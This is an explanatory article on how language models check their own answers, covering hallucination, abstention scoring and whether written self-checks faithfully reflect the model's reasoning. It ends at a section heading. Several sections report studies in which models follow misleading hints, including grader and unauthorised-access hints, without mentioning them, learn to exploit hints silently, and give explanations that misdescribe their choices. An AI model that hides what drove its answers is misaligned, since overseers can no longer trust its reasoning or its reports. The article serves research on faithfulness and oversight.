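# How language models check answers against their own knowledge, and whether the checks are faithful

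## What it means for a model to check its own answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to continue the text they receive. They answer many factual questions correctly and some wrongly, often in the same tone. One way to address this is to have the model check its answer before the user sees it, using only the facts it learned in training. Researchers call this self-verification, or a self-check.

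People want a model's self-check to make its answers more accurate and to show why it answered as it did. A check can improve accuracy without showing this, because the text that reads like checking may not be what determined the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

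p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the second token given the first.

Any facts the model has are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a table it looks up. Weights are also called parameters, so these facts are usually called parametric knowledge. A model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a high probability because its training text paired the two names many times. It may not have learned a birthday that appeared in a single obituary, but if asked, it still assigns a probability to every date and outputs one.

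OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an explainer for general readers, calls a confident false answer a "hallucination". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. The varied answers suggest that the model didn't have the date in its weights, since it would then probably have given the same one each time.

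Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token, will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof uses the model's own probabilities to classify answers. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). Apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate when generating answers is at least twice its error rate when classifying an even mix of valid and invalid answers this way. In a simplified setting, it follows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on capital cities, which appear many times in the training text.

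When a model's weights hold no trace of a fact, the knowledge whose absence led to the wrong answer is also missing when the model checks that answer. The best the model can do is abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know.

### A real film and an invented one

Suppose a user asks a model who directed the film "12 Angry Men", and the model drafts the answer "Sidney Lumet". Before giving that answer, it generates a verification question, one whose answer bears on whether the draft is right, such as "Which film was Lumet's first feature?" If it answers "12 Angry Men", the two answers are consistent, so the draft passes the check and the user sees Lumet's name. This is the correct outcome, since Lumet made his feature debut with the film in 1957. The model could also have drafted "William Friedkin", who directed a television remake in 1997. A question about the year or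 the cast might expose that mistake.

A model asked who directed "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist, may well draft "Sidney Lumet" because the title looks so much like "12 Angry Men", which he did direct. The pair of titles comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studies how models tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. If the model checks its draft by recalling Lumet's first feature, it gets "12 Angry Men". That does not support the draft, but it does not refute it either, because directors make many films. To reach a sound verdict, the model has to notice that it can recall no year, cast or plot for "20 Angry Men", and then abstain. Confirming a fact the model can recall is a different task from noticing that it can recall none, and a check could do well at one and badly at the other.

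### What an answer can agree with

Judging an answer wrong requires comparing it with the world, a document the user supplied, or what the model itself knows, and these comparisons can disagree. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is false after the 2024 games in Paris, but it agrees with what the model learned. In another case, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true of the world but contradicts the document. Asked about Storyhouse, an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, a model praises its unique collections, a claim with no basis in its training data.

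Researchers disagree about which of these mismatches to call hallucinations. In the survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) include any conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established world knowledge, such as naming the wrong mother for Afonso II of Portugal. Bang and colleagues object that agreement with the world is a separate matter, factuality, and that judging it requires an authority outside the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

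The distinction that Bang and colleagues draw is the useful one for self-checks. A model that checks "Tokyo" against its own knowledge will accept the answer, and even a better self-check would not catch the error. The same is true of a falsehood that the training text repeated often.

Training data also differs from knowledge. A fact can appear in the text without leaving a usable trace in the weights, or the model can recall it under one wording of a question but not another. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, a model drafts the answer Eisenhower. Asked the same question in other words, it correctly answers Truman. The most natural reading is that Truman was an encoded fact, one present in the weights whether or not the model can produce it when asked.

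Experimenters therefore need a working test of what a model knows. Ferrando and colleagues count a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. They discard the cases in between and acknowledge that lucky guesses can still make some labels wrong.

A self-check in this sense adds no new information. This distinguishes it from retrieval, in which a search supplies the model with documents, and from outside fact-checking, in which a separate system splits an answer into single claims and compares each with evidence it has found. A self-check can lead the model to abstain, and sometimes, as with Truman, it can bring up a fact that the draft missed, but it cannot give a model trained up to 2023 the host of the 2024 games.

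### Precision, recall and the reward for guessing

Once a model may abstain, a single accuracy figure no longer describes it. A question can end in a right answer, a wrong answer, a needed abstention (the model did not know) or a needless one (it did). Altinisik and colleagues combine these counts into two measures:

precision = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

recall = right answers / (right answers + needless abstentions)

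Precision is the share of given answers that are right, and recall is the share of known answers that the model still gives. Raising one often lowers the other. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Google's small model Gemma-2-9B originally answered 77.0% of questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Altinisik and colleagues then applied knowledge probing, a method that trains a model to refuse questions it earlier got wrong. Wrong answers fell to 6.9%, but right ones fell to 64.3%, and the model needlessly abstained on 13.4% of all questions. Precision rose from 77.8% to 90.3%. Recall was 82.8%, so the model withheld about one in six known answers.

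"Knew" here means that the original model had answered correctly, which makes the measure a little generous. In the Peanuts example, the model detected a conflict between Eisenhower and Truman and abstained. This counts as a needed abstention because the draft was wrong, even though the model had just produced the right name.

Most tests of language models ignore these distinctions. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the better policy. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam in which students lose nothing by bluffing, and argue that models bluff because developers select and tune them by such scores.

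Kalai and colleagues showed the effect by running two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first ran the models without mentioning the scoring, then instructed them to make a best guess every time.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
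| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but its precision is about 21%, compared with about 43% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy was not due to less knowledge. When told to guess, it overtook o4-mini, which means that its abstentions had held back some right answers along with many wrong ones.

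Scoring models only on accuracy discourages self-checks, because it counts the right answers lost when a model abstains but not the wrong answers avoided. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. With GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right gains points on average only when p − (1 − p)L is above zero, or p exceeds L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. With penalties stated, the two-answer check raised the scores of all four models in the experiment. This shows that ordinary grading makes a useful check look harmful, but the experiment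 does not measure how much of the bluffing in current models comes from grading.

### Where a check can happen

The check in the film example was written out. A model can write its draft, verification question and verdict in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer. Chain-of-Verification is one method for doing this.

A check can also be a number, such as the probability the model assigns to its draft or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. The three different dates a model gave for Kalai's birthday would score low on the second measure.

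A check can also consist only of signals in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question, and produce no text. Ferrando and colleagues found one signal in Gemma 2 that responds to names the model can recall facts about, such as "12 Angry Men", and another that responds to names it cannot, such as "20 Angry Men".

### Two meanings of "faithful"

A written check is the only one of these that an ordinary reader can follow, so it matters whether the reader should believe it. Researchers discuss this question using the term "faithfulness", which has two easily confused meanings.

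In the older usage, faithfulness is agreement between an output and a source or the facts. Zhang and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to this idea, as it referred to output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to its source text. They give the example of a summary that changes a man's name from Hill to Lucas.

In research on explaining models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. This is the main sense of faithfulness for self-checks. A faithful self-check draws on what the model knows, affects the final output, and matches what the model writes about it.

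The two senses would differ in the film example if the model's answer was fixed as Lumet before it wrote any of the check, and would have stayed the same whatever the verification question returned. Every sentence of the check might be true, and the answer would be right, but the check would be unfaithful as an account of how the model reached the answer. A check can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, as when a model does consult its knowledge, retrieves Tokyo, and reports that result.

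Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Usefulness doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help, because the sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Similarly, a self-check that improves accuracy may still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

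Nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning to compare it with an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would drop the yes-or-no verdict and ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, and a self-check might be faithful for famous films but not for obscure ones.

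## What makes a self-check faithful

During a self-check, a model recalls something, reaches a verdict on its draft, acts on that verdict or ignores it, and may write an account of what it did. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, so a definition of a faithful self-check needs several conditions:

- Source: the verdict depends on facts the model recalls, and not on the wording of the draft.
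- Discrimination: wrong drafts fail the check more often than right drafts.
- Use: forcing the verdict to "pass" or to "fail" would change the final output.
- Report: the written account describes the comparison that the model made.

No single paper sets out these four conditions, which combine separate lines of research, and most of the experiments below bear on only one of them. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat them separately. In the study, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. Removing one direction from its activations changed its conclusion in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the reasoning step linked to that direction affected the answers. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, which had the code, the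 reasoning and the reference answer, matched the human grades on only 42% of the analyses. Labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Evidence that reasoning affects an answer therefore does not show that an observer can judge the reasoning, and evidence about one part of a self-check should likewise not be taken as evidence about another.

The list starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and merely plausible explanations. They add two rules for testing faithfulness. People should not judge it by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A test also should not rely on the correct answers to the questions, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be as faithful as one of a right answer.

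An experimenter can test source, use and report within these rules by changing one thing and observing what follows. Measuring discrimination breaks the second rule because it requires the right answers. Discrimination still belongs on the list because a model can check a draft against its memory, act on the verdict and describe all this accurately, yet pass as many wrong drafts as right ones if its memory is wrong.

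### A verdict that comes from recall

Write V(K, D) for the verdict that a model reaches when it recalls the facts K and checks the draft D. The source condition then has two parts:

V(K, D) = V(K, D′) if D′ makes the same claim as D in other words

V(K, D) ≠ V(K′, D) if K supports the claim and K′ contradicts it

In the film example, a faithful self-check should give "Sidney Lumet, without a doubt" and "possibly Sidney Lumet" the same verdict. If the model recalled a different director for "12 Angry Men", the verdict should reverse.

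Models meet this condition only in part, because seeing a draft makes them more confident in it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then repeated the question and let the model change its answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice from a fictitious second model and a stated accuracy for that advice.

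Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the first answer was visible and the prompt contained no advice, Gemma never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This extra confidence was unwarranted, because the first answer came from the model's own weights and added no new information.

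Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model just copies the earlier answer it is shown. They used a task that the model always gets right, picking the even number out of two. When they displayed the wrong number as the model's earlier answer, it switched 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer. Both figures average over runs with different advice. The model was evidently still using the question, so its second answer drew on both its knowledge and the answer displayed as its own. This shows why the source condition is a matter of degree, although a written verdict might behave differently from a second answer to the same question.

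### A verdict that separates right drafts from wrong ones

A check discriminates when h > f, where h is the share of wrong drafts it flags and f is the share of right drafts it flags.

Suppose a model drafts answers to 100 questions and 70 are right. Its check flags 18 of the 30 wrong drafts (h = 60%) and 7 of the 70 right ones (f = 10%).

| | Check passes | Check flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
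| Right drafts | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong drafts | 12 | 18 | 30 |

If the model abstains on the 25 flagged drafts, it gives 75 answers, of which 63 are right. Precision rises from 70% to 84%, and the model keeps 63 of its 70 right answers, a recall of 90%. In general, if a share a of the drafts is right, then

precision after the check = a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

With the figures above, this is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12) = 0.84. The result is greater than a only when h is greater than f. Flagging 25 drafts at random would, on average, make h and f equal and leave precision at 70%.

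Many checks produce a score instead of a pass or fail. Researchers then usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The check in the table would have an AUROC of 0.75.

How well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones depends heavily on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, Qwen-7B reached an AUROC of 0.886. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it reached only 0.667. A distilled DeepSeek model reached 0.494 there, no better than guessing.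 TinyLlama, the smallest model tested, reached 0.363, which means it tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

Phalod also found that the phrasing of the check matters. A smaller Qwen model rose from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA when the prompt presented the task as an audit. The largest models in the experiment have about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that discrimination depends on the combination of model, prompt and kind of question, and that a good result on science questions does not carry over to questions about misconceptions.

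### A verdict that changes the output

Write Y(v) for the final output when an experimenter forces the verdict to be v and leaves everything else alone. The use condition is

Y(pass) ≠ Y(fail)

In the 100-draft example, a model that ignores its verdicts still gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, even if its check flags all 30 wrong drafts and none of the right ones.

The most direct evidence that a model can act on its own assessment comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions from SimpleQA with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. To find the direction, they took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference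 was weak, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply reflect whether the answer was right.

The model abstained on 66.5% of new questions when steered towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its knowledge had not improved, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

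Kumaran and colleagues distinguish the confidence signal from the policy that turns confidence into a decision. They estimate that changes in confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect of steering, and changes in the policy for about 26%. The split is a little less clean than these figures suggest, because the steering direction was derived from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it may contain part of the decision as well as the confidence. Even so, the experiment is good evidence for the use condition when the check is an internal signal. It doesn't establish whether a verdict the model writes out has the same effect.

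### An account that matches the check

A model can meet the other three conditions and still misdescribe what it did. For example, it might write that it accepted "Sidney Lumet" after recalling the director's first feature, when it actually accepted the name because it had seen its own draft. An experimenter can detect this only in a case where they know what influenced the answer.

Hint experiments create such cases. The experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer moves to that option, the hint probably caused the move, and the experimenter looks for a mention of the hint in the model's chain of thought. The score is

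acknowledgement rate = answers the hint changed, with the hint acknowledged / all answers the hint changed

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an authority figure seemed to favour or a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features shifted the models' answers but were never mentioned in the written reasoning.

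In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to do so but mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

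Young extended the test to 498 questions and 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

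The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first row is the closest to a self-check. Models were least likely to acknowledge the influence of an answer they believed they had given before, and a draft is such an answer. Together with the latitude experiment, this suggests that a draft can sway the verdict of a written check without the check mentioning it.

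These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% under a method that began by searching for keywords and 53.9% under the Claude judge, which also required the reasoning to depend on the hint. The ranking of hints is more informative than any single rate, though it also differs under the keyword method.

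Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Any explanation in words has to compress a computation spread across the whole network. The small Llama and Gemma models they studied failed the test at least 80% of the time. Given 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's hint at least once about 90% of the time, but more attempts hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual markers. They also found that reasoning that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of the hint's effect to the answer.

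The objection is partly right, since no account of a check can list everything that influenced it. But a user normally sees one chain of thought, not 16, and an omission matters more when the missing factor decided the outcome. If the model approved a draft mainly because the draft was its own, an account that mentions only the recalled facts leaves out the main reason.

A different approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models short profiles, for example of a heart patient, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer to a slightly altered profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

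gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% of the time with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models draw on some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

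Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, contrary to that principle.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop working because they rely on weaknesses that disappear as models improve. That had not yet happened with the models in Young's experiment, which followed between 20% and 45% of the misleading hints on average. The prediction test also has a weakness, since an explanation could predict behaviour well while misdescribing the model's inner process. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

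The same test would work for self-checks. If a model writes that it rejected "William Friedkin" because his version dates from 1997, a reader should be able to predict that it would accept him for a question about the 1997 remake. Neither the hint experiments nor the prediction test examined models' accounts of their self-checks, so the evidence for the report condition is indirect.

### Hard cases

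Most checks that work properly leave the answer unchanged. In the 100-draft example, 63 checks pass a right answer, and the user sees what they would have seen without the check. These checks can still meet the use condition, which concerns what would have happened if the verdict had been different. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a check is working or decorative, which means that it reads like checking but has almost no effect on the answer. An experimenter can tell by substituting a wrong draft and seeing whether the model rejects it, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with the even numbers.

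A verdict that the model copies from its draft fails the source condition, but it can still pass on discrimination. A model might write "certainly" in 63 of its right drafts and 12 of its wrong ones, and "possibly" in the other 25. A check based only on the adverb would flag 18 wrong drafts and 7 right ones, the same numbers as in the table, and would raise precision to the same 84%. The model's knowledge would have influenced its choice of adverb when it wrote the draft, but the model would not have consulted that knowledge again during the check.

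A model can also reach a sound verdict and ignore it. Kumaran and colleagues found something close to this when they told models to abstain if their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With a prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. When the threshold was 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases of the same instruction made it abstain more than 80% of the time. The model could follow the instruction, but whether it did depended on the wording. A check like this can meet the source and discrimination criteria without helping the user.

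Some written checks may help only because they add computing time, since every extra token means another run of the network before the final answer, regardless of what the token contains. Suppose writing a check raises the number of right answers from 70 to 75, and the answers stay the same when an experimenter forces every verdict to "pass" or every verdict to "fail". The check then improves accuracy but fails the use condition. The written explanation is also misleading, because it attributes the improvement to a comparison that had no effect. Researchers test whether the extra computing time alone helps by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler.

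The last case is a sincere check against a false belief. A model may have learned from its training text that people use only a tenth of their brains. If the model drafts that claim, compares it with what it recalls, approves it on that basis and truthfully describes the comparison, the check meets the source, use and report conditions. Discrimination depends on many drafts, so one mistake does not violate that condition, but the check would probably fail it over a whole set of popular misconceptions, as the low scores on TruthfulQA suggest. Such a check is still useful to a reader because the account reveals the false belief behind the answer.

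### What accuracy gains can establish

If precision rises because a model abstains on the drafts it flagged, the formula above implies that the check discriminates, provided there are enough questions to rule out luck. The rise does not always show that the verdict was used. If software outside the model withholds every flagged draft, the use condition holds by design. But if the model itself decides whether to abstain, an earlier confidence signal could produce both the written verdict and the abstention, in which case forcing the verdict would not change whether the model abstains.

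Higher accuracy after revision is weaker evidence that a self-check is faithful. A model that checks and then rewrites its drafts may get more of them right because the verdicts pointed to the errors, because it had a second attempt, or because it had more computing time. Shuffling the verdicts among the drafts before the revision can separate these explanations. If accuracy rises just as much with the shuffled verdicts, the original ones did not contribute to the gain.

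Neither kind of gain can establish where a check's verdict comes from or whether the model's account of the check is true. The check that uses only adverbs reaches 84% precision without using any facts, and its precision would be the same if the model invented a detailed account of what it had recalled.

A lack of improvement after a check is equally weak evidence against the check. The model may not act on a good verdict, or it may have made no errors to catch. Most tests also count only right answers, so they would show a fall from 70 to 63 in the 100-draft example.

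## When a second recall can correct the first

A self-check draws on the same weights that produced the draft, so it is not obvious why it should do any better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer would not give the right answer at the start. The objection has four steps:

1. A model's draft depends on its weights and the question.
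2. A self-check uses the same weights and adds no outside information.
3. Anything false or missing in the weights when the model wrote the draft is therefore still false or missing during the check.
4. The check therefore cannot know better than the draft.

The conclusion does not follow, because a draft may not use everything in the weights that bears on the question. A model's output depends on both its weights and the text in its context, and a check changes that text. A draft depends on p(answer | question), while a check may depend on p("true" | question, draft) or on the answer to a verification question. The same weights produce all of these probabilities, but the probabilities need not agree. For example, the same model can answer Eisenhower to one wording of the Peanuts question and Truman to another.

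The objection holds only for facts that aren't stored in the model's weights. A self-check can still correct a draft that missed a stored fact, so how much it can achieve depends on how often drafts miss such facts.

### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two causes of error. Their example is a model that cannot name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model may never have stored the fact that it was Oasis (an empty shelf), or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from this question (a lost key).

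Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of most leading models, so Calderon and colleagues used the models' outputs to infer which facts they store. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. In the encoding test, the model receives the article's opening up to the word "bassist" and must either continue the text or answer a question asking for the name. The opening reproduces the context in which the fact probably appeared during training.

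In the knowledge test, the model gets no article. Two questions ask for the bassist, and two give the bassist and ask for the band. The model answers each question eight times, and its grade is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

A fact counts as encoded if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if g exceeds 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The models answered the knowledge questions both with and without writing out reasoning first. They always did the encoding tasks without reasoning, so that they could not work out a fact they had not stored.

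The experiment covered 13 models from OpenAI and Google and produced more than four million graded answers. This table shows the share of facts in each category for five of the models:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
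| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The remaining facts, at most 1% for these models, are ones that a model failed to reproduce in the encoding test but got right with reasoning. It may have inferred or guessed them.

The smallest Gemma model has not encoded most of the facts, so a self-check has little knowledge to use. GPT-5 has encoded nearly all of them but cannot directly recall about a third. Reasoning recovered 64% of those, compared with about a sixth of the few facts that GPT-5 had not encoded. Across the models built for reasoning, recovery rates were 40–65% for encoded facts and 5–20% for the others. The difference is good evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

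More varied guessing could also have produced some of these gains, since a model that gives eight different answers is more likely to hit the right one. However, when the models built for reasoning reasoned, they gave the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Extra text may therefore help recall reliably only in models trained to reason, although the two groups also differ in size and training data.

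Misses were most common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the obscure ones.

GPT-5 also recalled more encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article (82.9%) than when it ran the other way (74%). On multiple-choice questions, the reversed form was no harder, and for nine of the 13 models it was easier. Models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce. This matters for self-checks, which also show the model a candidate answer. However, a self-check may show only a wrong answer, whereas a multiple-choice question always includes the right one.

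Rewording alone made no measurable difference to overall success in any of 104 comparisons. It may still help a model recall a particular fact, as it did with Truman, but it can also turn correct answers to other questions into wrong ones.

The definitions tilt the results somewhat towards recall failures. A model has two chances to show that it has encoded a fact but must pass all four questions to show that it knows it. For 40–50% of the facts that the larger models did not know without reasoning, they failed only the reversed questions, so they could produce the answer in one direction. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. For obscure facts from elsewhere, the share that models have not encoded is probably higher. Even so, the results refute the idea that an error in a draft normally means the model lacks the fact.

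### Recognising an answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the same gap in the numbers that a model computes. They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it had not come up, and scored every candidate. They then measured knowledge as

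K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A K of 1 means every right answer scored above every wrong one. The result depends on how the experimenter scores the candidates. One score was the probability of generating the answer, which determines the draft. Another was the probability of "True", the self-check score that Phalod used. A third came from a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations.

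The "True" score ranked answers better than the generation probability did for every model and every type of question. This is direct evidence against the last step of the objection, because both scores came from the same weights.

The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on output probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

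Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced "Volvo Buses". When asked to judge the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. Asking for a verdict therefore raised the right answer to a tie for first place, which would not have been enough to select it. Only the probe ranked both correct names, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above the wrong answers.

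The probe was trained on answers that researchers had labelled right or wrong, so its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler interpretation, that a more suitable context would bring out such hidden knowledge.

*Inside-Out* also shows the limits of a check that can only choose among existing drafts. Taking the model's most likely token at each step gave 21.2% right answers on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. Most of the possible gain was lost because the samples didn't include the right answer the probe would have chosen. To recover it, a self-check has to produce new candidates as well as judge existing ones.

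### How reasoning text brings facts back

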